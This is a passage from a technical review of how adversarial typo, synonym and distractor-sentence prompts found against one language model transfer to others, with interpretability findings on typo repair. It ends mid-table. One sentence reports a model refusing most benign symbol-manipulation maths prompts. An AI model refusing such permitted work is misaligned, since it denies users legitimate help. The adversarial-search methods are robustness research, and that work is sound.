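Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same error rates would reach. In the worked example, both models flip on 18 questions and neither flips on 898, so observed agreement is 0.916. Expected agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, which gives a kappa of about 0.26. This is moderate evidence of shared failure, but the models fail together because they find the same questions hard. Kappa treats all questions as equally likely to flip, so it can't distinguish shared difficulty from a shared response to the edits.

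It also helps to check whether both models give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues test whether the target model chooses one particular wrong label, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce it. Matching errors are weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions, where every model may tend to pick the same wrong option, so their rate also needs to be compared with the rate after random edits.

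### Keeping only the edits that worked

Borderline questions cause the illusion only when researchers select questions by their results on the source model. Yuan and colleagues do this when they attack 1,000 texts and test transfer on 500 that fooled the source. Gan and colleagues compare average scores over all the questions they edited, including those on which the search failed, so their comparison with random typos avoids this fault.

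Testers can reasonably select the prompts that worked on other models, since someone attacking a private model would naturally send only those. But the testers then have to try the random edits on the selected questions too, as in the bottom row of the table.

Selecting successes can also make transfer look too weak. Zhu and colleagues attack the instructions with the best clean scores, then test the target on only the edited versions that hurt the source most. Both choices favor scores that were partly luck, which inflates the source's drop. The target's scores played no part in either choice, so its drop isn't inflated this way, and comparing the two drops understates transfer.

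### Variation between runs

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. One cause is random sampling, which researchers usually switch off by making the model always pick its most probable token. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) shows that some variation remains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on which other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the model then continues from a different text. In one maths problem, the model added one extra word to a restated sentence and went on to answer 13 instead of 26.

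Rane ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 questions. Restarting the program changed whether the answer was right on 1.38% of them, and sending the same questions in a different order did so on 1.72%. Overall accuracy barely changed because the changes went both ways, so this noise affects studies that count flipped answers more than those that compare averages. The rate also depends on the model and the task. It was about 6% on a set of hard maths problems and below 0.5% on short multiple-choice answers. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two identical runs of 14 models differed on 5.37% of answers, and the number that differed for each model ranged from 0 to 32 out of 294 questions.

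These accidental flips happen mostly on borderline questions. When Rane changed server settings that should have had no effect, 70% of the flips came from the tenth of questions where the model's top two token choices were closest, although long answers predicted flips almost as well. A study that keeps every flip on the source model will therefore include some that the edit didn't cause, and the target model may well flip on those questions too. One repeat run is not enough to estimate the noise, because pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions. Rane recommends at least three runs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had only one run per prompt, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

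Repeating the clean prompt cannot replace testing random edits. Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons between edited medical prompts and repeated samples from unedited ones. The edit had more effect than sampling noise in 14 of them, but in 12 of those it had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Borderline questions don't explain every flip. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a user disputes the model's answer, rather than when the wording changes. The effect was several times larger when the model was nearly undecided, but in the most affected cases about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model had been certain. An edit could likewise overturn a firm answer, and if it did so in two models, random edits to the same question would rarely do the same.

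A small set of questions also makes the result less certain. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 100 questions per dataset, with three runs each. GPT-4's scores had a spread of less than one point across runs, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how much the score would vary with a different 100. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about three points. Testing the same questions with and without edits removes much of this uncertainty, but a small drop could still be chance. If four answers changed between right and wrong, and either direction was equally likely, all four would change to wrong one time in 16.

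### Points, percentages and chance agreement

Zhu and colleagues report performance drop rates, which divide the drop by the original score, while Gan and colleagues report drops in points. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about transfer. If a source model's score falls from 40% to 20% and a target model's falls from 80% to 60%, both lose 20 points, which suggests that the harm transfers fully. But the drop rates are 0.50 for the source and 0.25 for the target, which suggest that only half of it does.

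Measures of agreement are even easier to misread. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models 11 wordings of each query and checked whether the same wording was worst for all of them. Two Gemma models shared a worst wording in 13% of cases and three Llama models in 2%, which the researchers took as a sign that bad prompts are mostly specific to a model. But if each model's worst wording were random, two models would agree in 1/11 of cases, or 9%, and three in 1/121, or 0.8%. So the Gemma models agreed little more often than chance, while the Llama models, despite their lower figure, agreed more than twice as often as chance.

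Cao and colleagues also compared full rankings of the 11 wordings, using a measure called Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank them identically. For m models with unrelated rankings, W averages 1/m, so its baseline depends on how many models there are. The average correlation between pairs of models, which is zero for unrelated rankings, is a fairer comparison:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

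| Models | Number | Kendall's W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 | 0.548 | 0.10 |
| Llama | 3 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.548 is "strong" agreement and 0.238 is "weak", but the correlations are nearly the same, and both are small. These results support the view that the wordings that cause trouble mostly differ from model to model, but not the claim that agreement falls sharply outside a model family.

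### An adequate test

A study needs the random-edit control before it can claim excess transfer at all. Without a base transfer rate it can still show that transfer exists, but it can't fairly rank the targets. An adequate test would do the following:

1. Choose the edits using the source alone, and check that they leave the correct answer unchanged and remove nothing needed to find it.
2. Run them unchanged on several targets, including some built quite differently from the source. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that image studies had overestimated transfer by testing mainly on similar networks.
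3. Give the same targets several random edits of each question, matched to the searched edits in number, kind and share of tokens changed.
4. Report results for every question attacked. If a study keeps only the successes, compare searched and random edits on those questions alone.
5. Run each condition at least three times, or use software that removes variation between runs.
6. Publish clean, random-edit and searched-edit scores in points, and give excess transfer with a margin of error calculated from paired results on the same questions.
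7. When ranking targets, add each one's base transfer rate or, failing that, the success rate of a direct attack on it.

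## How often do typo and synonym prompts carry over to other models?

For edited instructions, the main evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT, Vicuna, and two open Google models, T5-large and UL2. For each dataset and type of instruction, they took the edited versions that most lowered one model's performance (the source) and gave them to the other three (the targets). With seven attacks and 12 source-target pairs, this gives 84 average performance drop rates (PDRs). The table shows some of these beside the averages for attacking models directly. The last column averages the nine pairs whose target is not Vicuna.

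| Attack | Direct attack | T5 to ChatGPT | UL2 to ChatGPT | ChatGPT to T5 | UL2 to Vicuna | Nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack (synonyms) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.70 | 0.08 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| TextBugger (mostly typos) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.84 | 0.02 |
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
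| Rewrites by way of other languages | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| StressTest (irrelevant statement) | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| CheckList (random string) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

Zhu and colleagues call this transfer marginal, and typos barely transferred at all. DeepWordBug's misspellings lowered a model's score by 17% on average when the search ran on that model, and by about 1% when it ran on another. Synonyms carried over better, especially from T5-large to ChatGPT, where the drop was 0.18. But some of those synonyms may have changed the task, and without random synonyms for comparison, we can't tell how much of that drop reflects a weakness the two models share.

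Zhu and colleagues also conclude that transfer is inconsistent, because the standard deviations tend to be larger than the averages. This is true of 83 of the 84 averages, and in the other case both numbers are zero. But it is also true of all seven of their direct attacks, so it doesn't set transfer apart. An average can also be reliable despite a wide spread between prompts if there are enough of them. If the tests used at least one prompt for each of four types of instruction on each of 13 datasets, each figure for ChatGPT would be based on at least 52 prompts. The BertAttack result from T5-large to ChatGPT (0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.32) would then have a standard error of at most 0.04, so the average would be well above zero. The DeepWordBug result for the same pair (0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06) would have a standard error below 0.01, which makes the failure of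 those typos to transfer a fairly precise finding.

"Marginal" compares the harm to the target with the harm to the source, but it is at least as useful to compare it with the harm a direct attack does to the target. Averaged over all seven attacks, ChatGPT has a PDR of 0.18 when attacked directly and 0.04 with prompts from the other three models. The figures are 0.13 and 0.02 for T5-large, and 0.08 and 0.02 for UL2. Transferred prompts therefore did between about a fifth and just over a quarter of the harm of a direct attack. This comparison is rough, since the transfer test used only the most harmful prompts from each source and the direct averages include all of them. It still casts doubt on the conclusion that prompts transfer better to ChatGPT than to the Google models, because direct attacks also harmed ChatGPT more.

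The results for Vicuna are weak evidence of whether adversarial prompts transfer to it. Of the 21 averages with Vicuna as the target, 13 are negative, meaning the edits improved its score. BertAttack prompts from T5-large have an average PDR of −1.39, so Vicuna's score more than doubled on average. Vicuna probably often failed to give a usable answer to the clean prompt, so an edit that happened to help could produce a very negative PDR. The standard deviation for that pair is 5.67, so a few such prompts probably dominate the average.

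Of the four models, Vicuna produced the prompts that carried over least. They had average PDRs of 0.03 on ChatGPT, 0.03 on T5-large and 0.01 on UL2, although Vicuna itself was by far the easiest to harm. Perhaps almost any edit works on a fragile model, so the search can stop at one too weak to affect a sturdier model.

### GPT-4's score is a transfer result

Prompts found on ChatGPT appear to have harmed GPT-4 more than any other target. Their average PDR was 0.08 on GPT-4, compared with 0.06 on Vicuna, 0.03 on T5-large and 0.02 on UL2. This ranking is tentative because the prompts may have been selected differently for GPT-4 than for the other models. GPT-4 is still one of the two most robust models in the benchmark, but its score comes from these transferred prompts.

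The average also hides large differences between tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT on all tasks, but their own figures show the opposite for film reviews and reading comprehension. On film reviews, prompts found on ChatGPT had a PDR of 0.24 on GPT-4 and 0.17 on ChatGPT itself. On reading comprehension, the PDR was 0.27 on GPT-4 and 0.22 on ChatGPT. On maths, it was only 0.02 on GPT-4, compared with 0.33 on ChatGPT, and on a few datasets the edits slightly improved GPT-4's results. Four of the 13 datasets account for over three quarters of GPT-4's total PDR.

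### Typos in the questions

Gan and colleagues put their typos in the questions and reached the opposite conclusion, calling the transfer "remarkable". They used Mistral-7B to find the typos, then tested the resulting questions on two sizes of Vicuna, Mixtral (a larger model from Mistral-7B's developer), ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the points of accuracy each model lost on maths problems (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU), averaged over versions with one, two, four and eight typos per question.

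| Model | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (source) | 13.6 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.0 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 9.0 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Mixtral | 8.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

These averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages are wrong. For example, Mixtral's average accuracy on GSM8K is 60.2%, not 60.9%, and the introduction lists ChatGPT's overall loss as 6.5 points when the correct figure is 6.8. The corrections don't change the overall pattern. Apart from GPT-4, every target lost between about 60% and 80% as many points as the source. Mixtral, which has the same developer as the source, was not the worst affected, since Vicuna-33B lost more.

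Gan and colleagues say that their typos had little effect on GPT-4, and they take this as a sign that it understands text about as well as people do. GPT-4's accuracy did fall by far fewer percentage points than the other models', but it made few errors to begin with. On 300 questions, 100 from each of three datasets, its errors rose from 37 without typos to 52 with eight typos per question, an increase of 41%. ChatGPT's errors rose from 92 to 127, an increase of 38%. The typos therefore multiplied both models' errors by about the same factor, though 300 questions are too few to estimate either percentage precisely. Whether GPT-4 resisted the attack depends on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors, and someone who relies on a model to be right would probably care about the errors.

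With four typos, GPT-4 lost three points on average, while the other four target models lost between 7.6 and 9.7. Typos that made a question unanswerable would have hurt GPT-4 too, so such questions could explain at most about three points of the other models' losses, unless GPT-4 had memorized some of the answers from its training data.

### What random typos did to the same model

Gan and colleagues tested random typos on only one of their target models, Vicuna-33B. The table shows its accuracy with no typos, with four random typos per question, and with four typos found using Mistral-7B.

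| Dataset | Clean | Random typos | Typos found on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| BBH | 52.1 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
| MMLU | 59.2 | 57.9 | 51.4 |

The searched typos lowered the model's score by 9.7 points on average, and the random ones by 0.7 (printed as 0.6). Excess transfer is therefore large, at about nine points. This is the best single piece of evidence that typos chosen for their effect on one language model harm another more than random typos do.

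Typos found by searching against Mistral-7B did between 9.3 and 10.5 points more harm to that model than random typos did, depending on which of two printed MMLU results is right. Vicuna-33B suffered nearly all of this extra damage too. If the search had mainly exploited quirks of Mistral-7B, Vicuna-33B should have escaped much of it, so the search seems to have found typos that harm models in general.

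One possible explanation for the nine-point difference is the extra space, which was more common among the searched typos than among the random ones. If extra spaces disrupt models more than other typos do, much of the difference could come from the kind of typo and little from the careful choice of which words to alter.

To estimate roughly how much this could explain, suppose that a quarter of the random typos were extra spaces, since there are four kinds of error, and that only these did harm. Each question with four random typos would contain one extra space on average, which would lower the score by 0.7 points. If harm grows in proportion to the number of extra spaces, four would lower it by about 2.7 points. That assumption is fair up to four, since one, two and four searched typos lowered Vicuna-33B's GSM8K score by 2.9, 5.6 and 11.8 points. The choice of words and letters would then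 account for the other seven of the 9.7 points.

But the share of extra spaces may have been smaller than a quarter. Most letters have several neighbouring keys, so a program that picks evenly among the possible errors for a letter would mostly pick those. If only one random typo in eight was an extra space, the same calculation gives 5.3 points, more than half the loss. For Mistral-7B, where random typos did more harm, even a share of one in four accounts for 10.5 of the 11.9 points. These figures are upper limits, because the other random typos must have done some harm too. Even so, the control does not separate the effect of choosing words well from the effect of using a more harmful kind of error.

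Gan and colleagues found that misspelled instructions left Mistral-7B's BBH score unchanged and lowered the average scores of Vicuna-33B and Gemma-7B across BBH and MMLU by only 0.1 points each. This is relevant to the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues because the misspellings had almost no effect on these models, which left little harm to transfer.

### Wordings that are bad for one model only

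Two other studies suggest that bad prompts are mostly specific to one model. Both wrote many versions of a prompt and checked whether the same ones did well or badly on different models. Neither searched for harmful edits.

Cao and colleagues took ordinary user requests, such as one for a story about a curious five-year-old boy, and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people then corrected. A version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers with its own. Llama-2-70B averaged 55% with the best wording of each request and 9% with the worst. Models agreed only slightly more often than chance on which wordings were bad, and the average correlation between two models' rankings of the wordings was 0.11.

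That correlation can serve as an estimate of transfer. If scores follow the rankings roughly in a straight line, a wording that is bad for one model should do about 11% as much harm to another. Each of the seven models scored about 17 points lower with its worst wording than with its average wording, so another model would lose about two points from that wording. Noise in the automatic judging would lower the correlation, so the true transfer could be somewhat higher.

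Cao and colleagues also found little overlap between models in which requests were sensitive to wording. They called a request sensitive for a model if its best and worst scores differed by more than a threshold. Then, for each pair of models, they divided the number of requests sensitive for both by the number sensitive for either. Over all pairs, this ratio was below 0.2, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They concluded that the most sensitive requests are often unique to a model. But if a share s of requests is sensitive for each model and the two sets are unrelated, the expected ratio is s ÷ (2 − s), which is 0.33 when half the requests are sensitive and 0.05 when a tenth are. Raising the threshold lowers s, so the ratio would fall even if nothing else changed, and the decline isn't evidence that the strongest sensitivities are unusually specific to one model.

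In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested five models on 550 hand-written instructions that varied in grammar and synonyms. The best instruction for one model often did badly on another. On two sets of film reviews, many scores dropped by more than 20 points. Some drop is inevitable, because the best of many instructions usually owes part of its score to luck. But luck can't explain all of it, since the instruction "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." got one small model to 97.6% on long film reviews and barely above chance on short ones.

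Their synonym results are more relevant here. The table shows how accuracy on short film reviews changed, in points, when another word replaced "review" in the instructions. The OPT-IML models are versions of OPT trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | "appraisal" | "commentary" | "critique" | "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | −1.3 | −1.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | −0.5 | −1.6 | −2.3 | +2.0 |
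| OPT 30B | −4.5 | −16.4 | −12.1 | −2.5 |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| OPT-IML 30B | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The word "commentary" lowered OPT 30B's score by 16 points, but it lowered no other model's score by more than two. On the longer reviews, the same word raised OPT 30B's score by three points. The ranking of words carried over slightly, since "commentary" and "critique" were the two worst words for three of the four OPT models, but the size of the effect hardly did. Leidinger and colleagues also scored only the model's preference among the permitted answers, so a model couldn't lose points by answering in the wrong format, as Vicuna probably did in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

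### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

The models in all these tests are old, and none were trained to reason at length before answering, as recent models are. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to reasoning models, but with added sentences, not typos or synonyms. They searched for these sentences using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't reason at length, and their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

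The researchers started with 2,000 maths problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, another model made up to 20 attempts to add text that would make V3 fail, and it succeeded on 574. R1 answered about 114 of these 574 altered problems wrongly, or 20%. When the researchers checked the failures by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer really was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 problems, or just under 10% of the 574. The researchers don't report how many of the 574 problems R1 would have got wrong without the added text. Problems on which V3 fails after repeated attempts are likely to be hard, so R1 may have failed some of the 55 anyway.

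In a second test, they picked three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each to 225 new problems, ran every version six times, and compared R1's errors with its usual error rate. The savings advice multiplied errors by 1.7 and the question about 175 by 2.0. If the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples, the cat sentence seems to have had no effect on R1 (1.0), but the abstract reports that it more than doubled the chance of an error.

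The reported failure rate rose threefold, from 1.5% to 4.5%. However, a problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gave the model three chances to fail. If R1 made errors independently 1.5% of the time, three attempts at the unaltered problem would include at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. For the other target, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the same calculation from its usual error rate of about 2.8% gives 8.2%, close to the reported 8.0%. A model tends to fail on the same hard problems, so its errors aren't independent, and three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce somewhat fewer failures than this. Even so, the comparison should have been with three such attempts, and that would probably have removed most of the threefold increase.

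The results for single sentences are fairer, but they concern very few errors. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four problems per run, so doubling it adds only three or four more. Rajeev and colleagues also didn't test irrelevant sentences that nobody had searched for, and those might have raised the error rate just as much. The question about 175 is relevant to the problem, because it suggests an answer. In one example, R1 found contradictions in its work on a triangle problem, cited the suggestion of about 175, and answered 175 instead of the correct 61.

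### The newest models

No published study seems to have searched for typos or synonyms that fool one model and then tried them on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Recent studies have given the same edits to many models without searching for harmful ones. They can't show transfer, but they measure how much harm unselected edits do, and edits found on one model would have to do more harm than that on other models to show transfer.

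Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026) changed a tenth of the words in each prompt by replacing a random letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with its reasoning mode off and 14.7 with it on. Some of this loss isn't the model's fault, because a typo could turn one number into another, which makes the original question impossible to recover. Even so, if typos chosen to fool a small model lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14 points, a similar number of random typos might lower it just as much. The excess transfer, meaning the loss beyond what random typos cause, could then be zero.

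A tester also cannot use the effect of random typos on one model to predict their effect on another. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models on noisy questions, found that robustness depended on both the model and the dataset and had no clear link with model size.

The type of edit also matters. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed changes of structure and format to problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost much more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A test that measured only accuracy would count these refusals as successful transfer, even though the model never misread the problem.

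### Why the two main studies disagree

Both main studies used ChatGPT as a target, possibly in different versions, so their results for it can be compared directly. Typos that Gan and colleagues put in the questions gave it an average PDR of 0.10, while those that Zhu and colleagues put in the instructions gave it 0.02. The harm from direct attacks was much closer, at 0.21 for Mistral-7B in the first study and 0.19 for typos in the second, although fragile models such as Vicuna raise the second figure. The studies therefore differ most in how much of the harm carried over.

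The two studies most likely got different results because they edited different parts of the prompt. A misspelled instruction may make a model fail for a reason peculiar to that model, such as how it formats an answer. But every model needs the same few words to solve a maths problem, so typos in those words are more likely to hurt all of them. Nobody has tested this with the same models, search and number of typos in both the instruction and the problem, and the two studies also used different tasks.

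In instructions, synonyms transferred better than typos, with an average performance drop rate (PDR) of about 0.07 compared with 0.01, but the hand-picked synonyms that hurt OPT 30B had little effect on other models. Neither main study changed the questions using synonyms found by search. A change of meaning there would produce even more false transfer.

Among the five target models in Gan and colleagues' study, better models didn't consistently lose fewer points. Vicuna-13B had the lowest score on unaltered GSM8K prompts but lost fewer points on that benchmark than Vicuna-33B, Mixtral or ChatGPT. Only GPT-4 had a distinctly smaller loss, and its errors still grew by as large a proportion as ChatGPT's.

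The results on paraphrases are compatible with typos transferring between models. Two models can rank fluent wordings almost independently and still both fail when a search puts typos in the key nouns of a maths problem. These studies don't establish how often this happens beyond what ordinary typos would cause. Vicuna-33B is the only target with a random-edit control, which used a single number of typos and a milder mix of errors than the attack.

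## What happens inside a model when a word is misspelled?

A typo harms two models only if both misread the word or use it badly. This happens less often than it might seem, because language models recover from most misspellings. They often reconstruct the intended word within the first half of their layers, using the remaining correct letters and the rest of the prompt. Researchers can observe much of this process, which gives them some idea of which failures two models are likely to share.

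### One wrong letter, different tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts from single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. Each join adds a token to the list. To split a new text, the tokenizer makes the same joins in the same order, so it always splits a given word the same way.

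The word "young" is common enough to have its own token. In the misspelling "youneg", an example from Tsuji and colleagues, the extra "e" separates the "n" from the "g", so the tokenizer can't complete the joins that form "young" and returns "you" and "neg" instead. A person can still recognize "young" in the misspelling, but the model receives a pronoun and a fragment found in words like "negative".

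The tokenizer's usual way of splitting a word is only one of many. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, each of which can be split or left intact, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split it, or 16 for "young". Training normally uses only one of these, but the model can still interpret most of the other 15.

### Putting the word back together

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that have their own token and cut each at random into two to five pieces. They gave the pieces to Llama2-7B after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At every layer, they compared the representation of the last piece with the starting list of numbers for each token, and counted the word as recovered if the nearest list belonged to the original word. By layer 15 of 32, the model had recovered more than 80% of the words.

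When the words had typos instead (two letters swapped, one dropped or one added), the share of words recovered peaked at about 40%, at roughly the same depth. If a match at any layer counts, the share is 93% for odd splits and 66% for typos. So typos seem to make a word harder to recover than odd splits do. But this method checks only a word's last piece, so it would miss any misspelled words that the model works out later in the text.

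The model rebuilds the word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of the word draws heavily on the pieces before it through attention, which moves information between positions in the text. After that, the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately, add something close to the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed these additions for words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", the share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of additions at random had little effect.

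The model also relies on the rebuilt word to answer questions. It named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% of the time when the name was cut in two. Removing random additions lowered the 88% to 74%, and removing the ones that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Extra spaces were the most common error in the typos that Gan and colleagues found by searching, which may be partly because they make it harder for a model to rebuild the original word. Byte-pair tokenizers don't join pieces across a space, and a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it. "Object ve" therefore reaches the model as a complete word followed by the start of another, with less evidence in the input that the two belong together as "objective". Nobody seems to have compared how well models rebuild words after each kind of typo, which would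 be a simple way to test this explanation.

An extreme version of the splitting test gives the model every letter as a separate token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models and looked for the original tokens among the five nearest matches at each position. The table shows their results on easy school science questions.

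| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single letters | Most tokens recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy, so this measure of recovery doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. The timing of recovery may matter more. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers about a quarter early and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. Yang and colleagues then erased the recovered words from the representations. Erasing them from an early layer onwards greatly lowered accuracy in all three models, even in Llama, where few words had been recovered by then. Erasing them only from the late layers made little difference, so Llama's late recoveries seem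 to come too late to have much effect on its accuracy.

These comparisons between families depend on how researchers read a word out of a representation. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to the same 50 sentences, each ending in a common misspelling. One method finds the nearest starting list of numbers, much as Kaplan and colleagues did. By that method, the intended word first appeared at 12% of the model's depth on average in OLMo3-7B and at 98% in Gemma3-12B, which in practice means Gemma almost never recovered it. Their own method cuts the last piece off from the rest of the text, runs it through the remaining layers and looks at the result. It gave averages of 30% for OLMo3-7B and 21% for Gemma3-12B, and all five models in their main comparison fell within that range.

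The second method makes the model families look much more alike, but it is also biased. The remaining layers can do some of the repair themselves, so a result at an early layer shows only that one position already holds enough information to rebuild the word. The model may not have rebuilt it yet. A finding that two families repair words at different depths should therefore rest on more than one method.

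### Changing the pieces without changing the letters

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens, so if a model then fails, either change could be the cause. The typo may also have changed the meaning, as when "Time-bound" became "Tie-bound". Splitting the same text into different tokens avoids this problem because the letters and the correct answer stay the same. Any drop in accuracy must then come from how the model handles the tokens.

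Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* on 20 benchmarks with three models trained to follow instructions. When the text was split at random into smaller pieces than usual, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73%. When it was split into single letters, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%. On GSM8K maths problems, splitting into letters lowered Qwen's score by 8.5 points and OLMo's by 35.8. Qwen's loss is small considering that this disrupts nearly every word in the prompt, while a typo disrupts one.

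Untuned models, which had learned only to continue text and not to follow instructions, did much worse. They often understood the question but gave answers full of misspellings, such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model treat oddly split text as misspelled, and that the untuned ones continue it in the same style. Some of the harm typos do to an untuned model may likewise come from imitation rather than misreading.

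*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracked how this tolerance developed during the training of OLMo-2-7B. In one test, the trained model was shown a passage split into tokens in an unusual way, followed by the same passage split normally. If the model recognises the first copy, it should predict the second easily. The average loss per token fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to about 0.06 with it, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from 8% to 94%. Versions of the model saved earlier in training benefited less from the first copy.

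Jain and colleagues also measured how far an unusual split moves the representation of the prompt's last token. During training, this distance shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the last layer, and typos produced the same pattern. The growth doesn't show that the model does anything new with the typo in the last layer. They point out that the last layer in their figures differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, which divides each representation by its overall size and multiplies every number in it by a learned weight. If the distance shrinks before this step and grows after it, the most likely reasons are that the representations became smaller during training or that the weights became larger. Some of the shrinkage in the earlier layers could also be due to scale.

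A measure that allows for scale would settle this. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to find the layer at which typos show most clearly in each model:

J = (distance between the average clean and average misspelled representation)² ÷ (spread of the clean ones + spread of the misspelled ones)

Here spread means variance, summed over all the numbers in a representation. Doubling every number in every representation multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of J by four, so J doesn't change.

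Jain and colleagues also compared the two kinds of change on programming problems, and OLMo-2-7B solved more with typos than with unusual splits. They suggest that typos add useful variety by changing the text itself. But the prompts with unusual splits were also longer than those with typos, so the splits probably broke up more words. A fair comparison needs the same number of pieces in both versions, as Tsuji and colleagues used.

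### Are there neurons for typos?

Tsuji and colleagues wanted to find the parts of a model that repair typos. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the 5,000 definitions (1,000 for Llama) for which it was most confident of the correct word, so accuracy without typos is 100% by design. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most to the answer. Because the models were already confident of the answers, their accuracy with typos is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

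Each definition came in three versions: clean, misspelled ("you", "neg") and correctly spelled but cut into as many pieces as the misspelled one ("y", "oung"). A neuron in this work is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer computes on the way to its output. Each neuron got a score:

Δ = average value on misspelled inputs − the larger of its averages on clean and on re-split inputs

A neuron that responds to any broken-up word gets a low score, because it also responds to the re-split version. Tsuji and colleagues called the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons in each model "typo neurons". In Gemma 2, many of them were in the first fifth of the layers and few in the last fifth. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many were in the last fifth. All three families also had many in the layers between, which Tsuji and colleagues take as a sign that the middle layers in all three use the wider context to repair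 the word.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. The "middle" in this study runs from 20% to 80% of the model's depth, so it would contain 60% of the typo neurons even if they were spread evenly. Every model also has typo neurons by definition, because the method always picks the top 0.5%.

Switching neurons off is a better test. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on misspelled inputs from 0.86 to 0.73, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.87. But accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 1.00 to 0.84, without the typo neurons. If these neurons mainly repaired typos, switching them off would lower accuracy mostly on misspelled inputs, widening the accuracy gap between clean and misspelled inputs. The table gives this gap for all ten models.

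| Model | Misspelled, all neurons on | Gap | Clean, typo neurons off | Misspelled, typo neurons off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
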